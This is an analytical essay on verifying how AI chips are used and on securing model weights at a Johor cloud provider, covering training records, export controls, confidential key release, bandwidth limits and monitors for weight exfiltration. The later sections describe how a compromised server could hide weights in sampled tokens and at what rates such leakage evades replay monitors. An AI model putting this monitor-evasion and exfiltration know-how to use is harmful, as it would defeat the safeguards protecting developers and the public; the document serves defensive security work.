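Training on many chips requires much more communication between them than inference does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that measurements from network switches could reveal the traffic patterns typical of large training runs. The verifier would see how much data moved between machines and when, but would not need to read the data.

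A stricter option is to limit the network so that large training runs become impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could still carry text in and out, but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

If several such groups tried to train a 70-billion-weight model together, with updates of two bytes per weight, one full exchange would involve 140 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, that would take almost 39 hours, and ordinary training needs thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry hundreds of thousands of words of text every second.

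Developers could reduce this advantage by compressing updates or exchanging them less often. A single group can also train a smaller model. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year.

The method seems to need only minor changes to existing technology, but the provider would have to let inspectors examine and monitor its cables. The provider would also have to reserve those chips for inference, so the method poorly suits a cloud company that wants to rent them out for training the next month.

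### Signed records of training

A developer could keep a record that lets an outsider check its account of a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes on-chip meters that would count operations or clock cycles. Such a meter could replace the provider's estimate of utilisation, but chips would need a secure way to store and report the count.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a more detailed record based on hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the hash. Before training, the developer declares the hash of the training algorithm. Each entry then commits to the model's weights before and after an update, and the next entry must start from the weights the last one ended with. The entries are signed with keys from an attested program. A verifier rejects the record if the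 program is unknown, a signature is invalid or consecutive entries do not match.

This makes it hard to alter the record afterwards. The first entry is also tied to the starting weights and to a fresh random number, so the developer can't reuse an old record or secretly change the run's starting point. But a valid record covers only the run that produced it. The developer could carry out another run on different chips, so an auditor would also have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

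The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model. To learn more, a verifier could use confidential computing, which relies on hardware that keeps data encrypted in use so that the machine's operator can't read it. This could let a customer prove a particular fact, such as which program it ran, without showing the provider its code or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to support such proofs against a well-resourced state. A commercial tenant is a weaker opponent than a state, but one with physical control of the machines and a lot to gain could still attack them.

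### Re-running part of the work

A verifier can test a declared training history more directly by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method of this kind:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start of each, together with its end weights and a list of the data it used.
2. It publishes a combined hash of these files, which commits it to their contents.
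3. A random draw selects some segments. The draw takes place after the commitment, so the developer can't know which ones to prepare.
4. The verifier loads the saved state, repeats the training steps and compares the resulting weights with those the developer declared.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. *SciCheck* therefore uses a relative error:

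relative error = distance between repeated and declared end weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment

A small relative error supports the developer's account. The limit on this error needs to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to catch false segments.

The verifier may need to check only a small sample. Suppose the tenant's 90-day run has 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false. As with the chips in the racks, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, if the verifier recognises every false segment it checks. Repeating 59 segments takes about 0.6% of the computing used for the original run, or roughly 11 days on 100 H100s. If only 0.5% of the segments are false, the verifier needs 598 checks and about 6% of the original computing.

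Storage may be a bigger problem. The saved state of a model with 70 billion weights can take up around a terabyte, so 10,000 saved states would need about 10,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments after each epoch, a full pass through the training data, and deleting the rest. That would save little for a large language model that passes through its data only once, unless the developer made commitments more often.

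A developer of a closed model would also have to give the verifier its code, training data and intermediate weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing the repeat run in a data centre that both sides trust, and calls this "a tall order". In *OVIG* (2026), by contrast, the training task is public, so the auditor can reconstruct which data the provider should have used at each step. This could suit a company that hires a cloud provider to train an open model and wants to confirm that the provider did the work.

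A successful repeat run also doesn't rule out a second, secret run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines sampling with constraints meant to show that the declared history is the only one that fits. One constraint requires any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. The Johor provider could compare the models running on its servers with a list of declared ones, but it couldn't check a model that its tenant had trained there and taken elsewhere.

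Repeat runs are therefore feasible for cooperative developers of open models, but they are not yet ready to be used on a tenant that wants to conceal its work.

### Confidentiality and inspection

Customers have good reasons to resist these methods. A cloud provider's records can show when a company is preparing a new product, and the company's code and training data may be worth more than the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that, under the November rule, chip suppliers may also need to ask how a data centre's customers use their capacity. Some suppliers run cloud services or invest in them, so a provider may be giving this information to a competitor.

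Physical measurements can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could be useful for spying as well as inspection, while a meter that takes two readings a second on the main power supply reveals much less.

Complete confidentiality would also protect the tenants that the rules are meant to find. Confidential computing can stop the Johor provider from copying an innocent customer's data, but it also prevents the provider from seeing that a customer is training a forbidden model. The provider would then have to rely on attestation, power readings or the customer's word.

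A sensible compromise would be to begin with the least sensitive records. An independent auditor could see who owns each large tenant and how much total computation it uses, and tell BIS only whether the tenant complied with the rules. If a tenant declared that it would not use the chips for training, the auditor could install a meter on its racks. Only an unexplained result would justify asking for code or a repeat run, preferably on a machine that the auditor could not take away. The tenant would know these conditions before it signed its contract.

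Some providers may offer more transparency voluntarily. G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, is developing an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework aims to make the end use of computing more transparent, and that their methods could support it. If G42 both sells the computing and certifies how customers use it, G42 will have the same conflict of interest as a chip seller that inspects its own customers. Its assurances would be much more persuasive if independent auditors had access to the underlying logs.

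### Small dangerous workloads

Limits on computing work best against projects that need a lot of it. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. The people behind such a project might find enough chips domestically or smuggle in a few.

One server with eight H100s, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, performs about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^25. Its TPP is about 1% of the threshold in the November rule. Someone could use the server to adapt an existing biological model for a harmful purpose without coming near either limit.

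Lowering the limits would not solve the problem. A threshold that covered one server for a month could apply to more than a thousand customers in Johor alone, most of them doing ordinary work. The auditor would still have to distinguish a harmful biology project from vaccine research, which might use the same software and produce almost the same power trace. Checking whether the work fits the customer's business wouldn't help much either, because a biology laboratory would be expected to run small biology jobs.

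Identity checks are more useful here because a provider can screen every customer against sanctions lists, however little computing the customer rents. They will still miss someone with no record who gives a false name or uses another person's account, and tips from colleagues may be the only warning. Detection is even harder when someone else has already done the expensive training, because a person with a copy of a capable model's weights may need only one server to run it.

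## Why model weights cannot be inventoried like equipment

An inventory reveals theft only when something is missing, so it can show that a server was taken from a data centre but not that someone copied the model weights stored on it. After the weights are copied, the provider still has the original file, the developer's model still answers requests, and an inspector who counts everything gets the right total.

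### The five conditions applied to a file

The first condition is a claim on the holder. A contract can require the Johor provider to use an American developer's weights only to run the model, and to delete them when the contract ends. This claim is weaker than the Air Force's claim on an oscilloscope, because a repair company that returns the oscilloscope no longer has it, while a provider can return a file and still keep a copy. The contract also doesn't bind anyone who steals the file or gets it from the thief.

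Weights fail the second condition, that an inspector can tell each item from every other, because copies of a file are identical. The closest thing to a serial number is the file's hash, or digital fingerprint. An inspector can use the hash to check that a server holds the right model, but not to tell which copy it holds, because every copy has the same hash. A thief can also change the hash by slightly altering one weight, and the file remains, for practical purposes, the same model.

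A developer can watermark each customer's copy by making tiny changes to chosen weights. After a model called Miqu appeared online in January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. A watermark can help trace a leak only after the file turns up. It also identifies only the customer, whose servers may make hundreds of copies with the same mark.

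The third condition is a record, and ordinary service makes it hard to keep. Suppose the Johor provider runs the developer's model on 200 servers at midday and on 120 at night, when fewer people use it. Each server copies the file onto its own disk and then loads it into the memory of its chips. The main storage system keeps three copies in case a drive fails, and a backup goes to a second site.

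| Where the copies are | Midday | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage | 3 | 3 |
| Backup site | 1 | 1 |
| Server disks | 200 | 120 |
| Chip memory | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 404 | 244 |

The number of copies falls by 160 overnight without anyone doing anything wrong. A quarterly report would suit chips well, but for model weights it would be out of date within hours. The provider could log copies automatically, since the software that runs the servers has to track which of them hold the model. But the log would contain only the copies that this software made.

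Half of the auditors' two-way test still works for the fourth condition, an outside check. An inspector can confirm that each copy listed in the log exists. The other half, finding an object and looking for its record, fails because an unlisted copy could be anywhere. Sampling doesn't help much either. It can detect hundreds of missing chips, but a single hidden copy of the weights is enough to do the damage. If that copy is on one of *N* drives, an inspector who searches *n* of them finds it with probability *n* ÷ *N*, so a 95% chance of finding it in a building with 5,000 drives requires searching 4,750. The copy may not be in the building, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up only 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

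Finally, failure has to have consequences for the holder. A penalty for losing weights is possible, but only after someone notices the loss, when it is too late to limit the harm. A smuggler with 500 stolen H100s has only the computing power of those chips, which shrinks as they break down, but a thief with one copy of the weights can make a thousand more in an afternoon. Seizing the original memory stick would not remove any of those copies.

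### An honest certificate and a perfect count

Suppose the developer's contract with the Johor provider ends on 31 March. An engineer deletes the weights file from main storage, clears it from the servers and signs a certificate that no copies remain. The engineer doesn't know that another team keeps monthly backups for a year. In August a storage fault forces that team to restore an old backup, which puts the weights back on a working disk five months after the engineer certified their deletion.

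The certificate was issued in good faith but was wrong, and an inspection on 1 April would have supported it. An inspector can watch someone crush a failed chip, but finding no file on a disk shows only that the file isn't where the inspector looked. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the data is, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives make this worse because even when a file is overwritten, they tend to write the new data to fresh cells and leave the old ones intact for a while.

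A better deletion certificate could make a narrower claim by listing every system that might have held the file, including backups and their expiry dates, with a signature from whoever runs each system. The developer would treat the deletion as complete only after the last expiry date had passed. This would prevent most honest mistakes, but not a deliberate lie.

Even if nobody makes a mistake, an inventory can miss a copy of the weights. Suppose that one night an engineer whose job is to load the weights onto servers also sends a copy to a rented machine in another country. An inspector who arrives the next day finds 404 copies, which matches the log. Every hash is correct and the chips pass attestation. The provider could pass the same inspection every day for a year. Counting copies would never expose the engineer, though a record of who read the file, or of how much data left the building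 that night, might.

### Secrets that governments do account for

Governments had this problem with paper documents long before they had it with model weights. US rules for Top Secret material have traditionally required holders to number each copy, keep a receipt for every transfer and count the copies each year. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, took volumes of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, out of his office safe, photocopied them at night and brought them back. A count the next morning would not have revealed the copying, because no volumes were missing.

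Numbering still shows who had which copy, so a lost one can be traced to a particular person, and it discourages casual copying. It works best when the copies are few and hard to reproduce. Ellsberg needed many nights to photocopy the roughly 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, but copying 140 gigabytes of model weights over a fast connection takes minutes.

Cryptographic keys are a closer comparison because they are only information, and anyone who copies one can use it. The US government issues the keys for its secret communications through accounts, each with a named custodian who signs for the keys, counts them at set intervals and reports their destruction. A central office tracks the most sensitive keys by serial number from production to destruction. Some paper keys come in sealed canisters that show whether anyone has pulled out a strip early, which helps detect unauthorized reading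 as well as removal.

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, defeated this system for years. From the late 1960s he photographed key lists and sold the pictures to the Soviet Union, leaving the lists where they belonged. For part of that time he was a custodian. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

Because the Navy changed its keys regularly, often daily, each theft did limited damage. A photograph of one month's key list could decrypt that month's messages but not the next month's. Walker therefore had to keep stealing, which gave investigators more chances to catch him. Model weights don't expire, so a stolen model works just as well after its developer has withdrawn it. It loses commercial value as better models appear, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so in five years.

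Export law regulates the act of giving someone access to copyable things, rather than the number of copies. Sending a controlled design file to a foreign company is an export even though the sender keeps the original, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as one too. Companies must keep records of these acts. Properly encrypted data is largely exempt until someone hands over the means to read it. This approach suits weights better than an inventory does, but it depends heavily on honest exporters, because if someone emails a copy without recording it, no file goes missing to reveal the transfer.

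Of the features that make these systems work, named holders apply best to model weights. A developer could list the people, programs and machines able to read its weights, and that list would be far shorter and more stable than a list of copies. Limiting the number of copies is only partly possible. The developer could limit the number of sites, but a busy site needs hundreds of copies to serve its customers. A person's permission to read the file can be set to expire, but this has no effect on a copy that has already left.

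### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights through an export classification called 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exporting them to any country required a licence. BIS used training operations as a proxy for a model's capability. The 10,000 chips in Johor would take about 290 days at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, puts the threshold at roughly double the operations used to train the most advanced models of the time.

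Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its datasheet, but a weights file does not show how many operations were used to train the model. An official who found unlabelled weights on a seized laptop would have had to find out how they were trained before knowing whether the control applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights produced in a foreign data centre if the chips that produced them were under US export control. The weights of a sufficiently large model trained on H100s in Johor would therefore have needed a US licence to leave Malaysia. BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if they were helping to train such a model for a company based outside a group of close allies. Because of the weights' "digital nature", BIS saw a substantial risk that they would go abroad, so the provider was supposed to ask whether the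 customer planned to export them.

The BIS guidelines required approved data-centre operators to inventory their chips, but for model weights they limited access rather than counting copies. In half-yearly reports, operators had to account for their chips at each site, including any they had lost, broken, moved or resold. For weights, the same guidelines set conditions on where operators could store them, who could work in the building and how fast data could leave. Operators also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data.

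The storage conditions could have determined which companies ran American models in Johor. Malaysia was not in the group of close allies, so a Malaysian-owned provider would generally have needed a licence to receive controlled weights. A Japanese-owned provider there could have received them without a licence if its facility met the security standards.

### Which versions count as the same model

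Anyone who controls or records weights has to decide which files count as the same model. People constantly make new versions of a model, and a rule that covered only exact copies would be easy to avoid.

Compression is the simplest case. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 140-gigabyte file at 16 bits per weight shrinks to about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. This changes nearly every stored number and the file's hash, but the model often behaves almost as before. Under the January 2025 rule, foreign-produced weights stayed controlled after quantisation. A reporting rule could sensibly list the compressed file as another form of the original too. Its drafters would still have to decide how much compression can degrade a model before the file no longer counts as one.

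Even a full-precision copy can look like a different file. In a simple neural network with two units in its middle layer, the output is:

output = *v*₁ *f*(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ *f*(*w*₂*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *f* is a fixed function, and the *w*s and *v*s are weights. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the order of the numbers but not the sum. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders. An inspector who compared two such files line by line would find few matches. Someone with both files could probably line the units up again, but would first need a reason to suspect that the files were related.

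Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, is harder to classify because the amount of training varies so much. The January rule kept foreign-produced weights under control after fine-tuning and specified no amount of extra training that would free them. A separate condition let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That would take 2,000 H100s about a year at 40% utilisation, while many customers fine-tune in an afternoon.

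Some fine-tuning doesn't produce a new full-sized file at all. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the original table of weights *W* stays fixed and the customer trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The Johor provider might hold one copy of the original and hundreds of these add-ons, each from a different customer. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the provider has one model or hundreds, and whether the developer or the customer must report an add-on. Because an add-on is useless without the original, a reasonable rule would require reporting the original in full and keeping only a list of the add-ons and their owners.

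A merged model combines the weights of two others, usually versions of the same original. The simplest method is a weighted average:

*W* = *λW*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*W*₂

Suppose the first model is controlled and the second is public. Merging them takes minutes and involves no training, so counting training operations doesn't clearly show whether the result should be controlled. A simple rule could treat every descendant of a controlled model as controlled, but it would also cover a merged model in which *λ* was 0.01 and the controlled model contributed almost nothing. If BIS set a minimum share instead, people could keep the controlled model's share just below it, much as companies can keep an ownership stake just below 50%. Either rule would require developers to record which models a new model was made from, because the finished file doesn't list them.

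In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model need not contain any of the original's weights, so comparing the files would not reveal the connection. The developer needs only a customer account to collect the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. The new model can also be much smaller than the original, so training it might take fewer than 10^26 operations even if it could do much of what the original did.

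Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the student counts as a version of the teacher, and whether the operations used to generate those answers count toward the student's training total. Counting every student would include a huge number of models, many of them from developers who had only collected web pages that contained chatbot text. It makes more sense to treat distillation as a question of how customers use a model and leave it out of the record of weights.

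### What survived the November 2026 rule

No company ever had to apply these definitions. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, and BIS gave up on enforcing it that month. BIS removed 4E091 and the provision on weights made abroad in its November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Holland & Knight. So there are no audits, like those of missiles and aircraft parts, to show how well a control on weights would work.

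The November rule's clause on models trained for or supplied to restricted-country companies requires a licence only for the chips. It would not apply if a Singaporean company trained a model in Virginia and sent the finished weights to a client in Beijing, or if a thief copied weights from Johor without using the chips there to run them.

The National Law Review notes that the rule also covers "associated software and technology". This means software and technology for the controlled chips and servers, such as the knowledge needed to make them, rather than model weights.

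Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that removing the worldwide framework did not broadly lift export controls based on country or use. Unpublished weights can count as technology under general export law, so a developer would probably still need a licence to sell them to a company on the Entity List.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on advanced Anthropic models through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular items. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, a provision on emerging technologies. The government approved the deployment of one model, Mythos 5, to a set of American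 organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The letter's legal authority comes from the statute, so removing 4E091 would not by itself cancel the letter. The department can also change or withdraw such a letter without publishing a new rule, so outsiders may not know what it currently covers. This makes the letter a poor basis for a general system of accounting, though a letter can take effect much faster than such a system.

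Mayer Brown describes another developer that, at the government's request, limited a release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Both arrangements resemble a key account with named holders more than a property register. The partners presumably received access to the models rather than copies of the weights, and access is easier to withdraw.

### Published weights

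4E091 never covered published weights, which anyone may download and pass on. BIS also stated in its guidelines for approved operators that nothing in them prevented the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. A register would serve no purpose for a published model. Anyone with an internet connection could hold a copy, and the developer could not recall the copies or find out how many there were.

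*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this one left the control largely symbolic. The criticism has some merit, since a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them for everyone. But a developer that sells access to a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to give it away. The control was aimed at closed models, and regulators can still specify who should have a copy of those.

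Theft or a leak can make model weights public without the developer's consent. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online, and Meta's list of approved researchers no longer showed who had them. Although a lawyer could still distinguish this from intentional publication, an official keeping a record of holders could do little except mark the model as public and concentrate on models that hadn't leaked.

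A published model can also become the basis for a closed one. A company might download the model, spend months training it on private data and keep the result to itself. The original would remain outside any register, but the new weights would be a closed model with a known holder. A reporting rule would then have to say how much extra training makes the new model reportable, the same question that arises with other fine-tuned models.

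## Verifying who can read and copy weights on a provider's servers

Nobody can count every copy of a file, so a government that wants to stop model weights from spreading has to verify who can read them, who controls the encryption keys and how much data leaves the data center. A limit on outgoing data might have stopped the engineer who sent a copy from Johor to a rented machine abroad.

### How strong the protection has to be

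In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on securing model weights that gave the field a common scale. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

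| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

Developers and researchers now use the levels as targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, recommends levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. A later RAND report applies a similar scale to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain because it is also in documents, conversations and people's heads. However, a company's claim to have reached SL3 is only its own assessment unless an outsider has tested it.

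The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has made the most detailed attempt to turn a security level into requirements. It works with AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, so a data centre in Johor that serves the public could not comply, though several of the draft's methods would still be useful there.

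### Releasing the key only to approved chips

A chip has to work on unencrypted weights to run a model at a practical speed. Confidential computing confines the unencrypted weights to a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator's own software can't read or change. The developer can then hold back the decryption key until the environment proves what it is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.) In Johor it would work roughly as follows:

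1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. The provider can keep the encrypted file on ordinary storage.
2. A server starts a trusted execution environment with a small loader program inside. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one secret and one public.
3. The server's main processor and AI chips sign statements of their identity, settings and software, which also include the temporary public key.
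4. The developer's key service checks these statements.
5. If they pass, the service encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the environment with the matching secret key can open the message.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the environment, and the service logs the release.

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that sells this kind of service, explains that the check in step 4 tests whether the hardware is genuine, has the right security settings and is running the expected code. The settings matter because engineers can switch a chip into a debugging mode that lets them look inside the environment.

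The loader has to be trustworthy too, because it handles the unencrypted weights. The developer and the provider can both read its source code, build it separately and confirm that they get identical files. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could run one that still passes the check and use its flaw to steal the weights.

The key service could restrict the weights to chips whose location officials can verify. Before releasing the key, it would look up each chip in the register for Johor and require a fresh timing test. If a thief unplugged a server and took it to Shenzhen, the weights would disappear from the chips' memory, which holds data only while it has power. The server would have to request the key again, and the timing test would fail.

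Encryption would also solve the problem of the forgotten backup. If the developer had destroyed the key when the contract ended, the restored file would have been unreadable. This works only if nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted copy. A thief might also keep the encrypted file, hoping to break the encryption later.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the computing overhead at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. The overhead is lower for the larger model because most of it comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, and a larger model spends more time calculating for each piece of data it receives.

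### What each party would see and report

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres. The developer wants to protect its weights, the customers want to protect their data, and the operator has to protect its machines from both. Key release lets each of them check something without giving everyone access to everything. A government could ask for reports based on the same records:

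| Party | What it could see | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which chips asked for the key, when, and what software they ran | Refused or unexplained requests |
| Cloud provider | The encrypted file, the servers in use and the volume of outgoing data | Staff access, replaced chips and unusual traffic |
| Government | Totals from both logs, the list of approved sites and an auditor's test results | Violations, and warnings to other developers |

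The log of key releases would be much more useful than a count of copies. The Johor provider runs the model on 120 servers at night and 200 at midday, so the developer should see about 80 new releases each morning, plus a few for restarts and repairs. The developer would have reason to call the provider about a release at 3 a.m. to a server that the provider had not listed.

A government does not need the weights or the customers' prompts for any of this. But it could have the environment sign the hash of the loaded model, and compare that with the hash of the model its evaluators tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason for governments to care about custody. If strong security keeps the weights inside a known data centre, officials can monitor how people use the model by watching that data centre closely.

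All of this depends on who runs the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the easiest choice, but it gives the provider physical control of the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement breaks the assurance that the provider can't read the model. Someone who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the access rules and decrypt the weights.

A developer could instead run the service on its own machines, but it would then have to build and secure it. The strictest option is to generate the key inside a trusted execution environment and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest levels effectively require this. Even the developer's own staff couldn't read the key, but the environment would have to send out signed logs so that people could tell when it had used the key.

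### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can slow a theft even if every other protection has failed. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) |
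| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could finish copying the file before anyone responded to the first alert, whereas at 10 megabits per second a security team would have more than a week to notice. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would halve the transfer time, so the developer should calculate the bandwidth limit from the smallest version worth stealing.

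The limit has to apply to the whole site. If each of 200 servers could send 10 megabits per second, together they could send 2 gigabits per second and the file would leave in 67 minutes. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore puts the limit at the boundary of a "Weight Enclave", a separate network for the machines that handle weights. It calls for hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder could change a software setting. Anything too large for the connection would leave on encrypted drives under guard.

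Text takes up so little space that a tight limit on outgoing data can be practical. A token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step, is about four bytes of text. A site that produced 100,000 tokens a second would send about 3.2 megabits per second, well within a limit of 10 megabits per second. Images and video need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, which would leave more room for what customers read.

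NIST's draft also mentions rate limits, but only as an option for some high-security data centres. They are harder to apply at public cloud sites because many customers' traffic travels over shared connections. The provider would need to separate the servers that hold the weights from everything else, and an auditor would need to check that the weights could not leave by another route. Network limits also don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a memory stick.

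### Checking the model's answers

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of a model's weights in the server's ordinary answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random from several plausible ones, so a compromised server could use these choices to encode the weights. Because the answers would still read normally, this technique, called steganography, gets around filters that look for strange text.

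Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose replaying answers on a separate, trusted server. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, the trusted server should choose the same token:

chosen token = the one with the largest (score ÷ temperature + random number from the seed)

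The temperature sets how much the random numbers matter. If the original server chose a different token from the one the checker expected, it may have been hiding data, but it may also have rounded a number differently. Rounding changes the choice most often when two tokens are almost tied, so the checker gives more weight to a mismatch when the expected token was well ahead.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open models with up to 30 billion weights. For one of them, they estimate that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data without being detected. If a site sent out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of one. If the site were limited to sending 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about five years instead of nine days, provided that the site sent out only answers that the trusted server could check.

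Replaying an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process it in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues say this kind of processing is typically 3 to 10 times faster. Replaying every answer would therefore need roughly 10% to 33% more computing, and replaying a random 5% would need less than 2% more.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 10^-2 (1%) and the introduction as 10^-2 per cent (0.01%). If the rate applies to each token, a site producing 100,000 tokens a second would raise 1,000 false flags a second at the higher figure and ten at the lower one. People couldn't investigate even ten a second, so the site needs a way to combine the evidence.

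*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides one. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the earlier paper. The three researchers set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It then raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. The earlier paper had not specified an alarm rule, so this tested one possible way to use the method.

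Their own monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Honest answers multiply the score by 1 on average (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), so the score doesn't tend to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row raise it from 1 to about 915, past the alarm threshold of 200. The real monitor adjusts *λ* as it goes and averages seven such scores.

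The design keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitor runs. That guarantee holds only if the model, the server software and the mix of prompts don't change after the monitor is set up. In tests on four models, the monitor caught every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The test streams came from resampling a fairly small set of answers, so the result needs repeating on a busy commercial service.

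An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where tokens were almost tied. The monitor detected this on one model at about 0.026 bits per token but missed it on another at 0.030 bits. At 0.030 bits per token, a site producing 100,000 tokens a second would take about 83 years to leak a terabyte.

A typical encryption key has only 256 bits, which could be leaked in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the key to decrypt them. The developer should therefore limit the movement of encrypted files too, and use a different key for each site so that a leaked key decrypts fewer copies.

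Replaying answers can also show whether the provider is running the declared model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a related method that can distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger evidence, but for a medium-sized model they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. A correct answer doesn't show whether anyone has copied the weights, since copying leaves the weights on the server unchanged. The checker also needs the customers' prompts, so customers who want privacy would have to insist that the replay run inside another trusted execution environment.

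### Recognising a leaked copy

A developer who suspects that a model online is a copy of their own can check it for a fingerprint, a feature that survives when someone renames or slightly alters the model. One way to create a fingerprint is to train the original model to give odd, fixed answers to a set of secret questions. An investigator can then ask the suspected copy those questions through an ordinary customer account, without seeing its weights.

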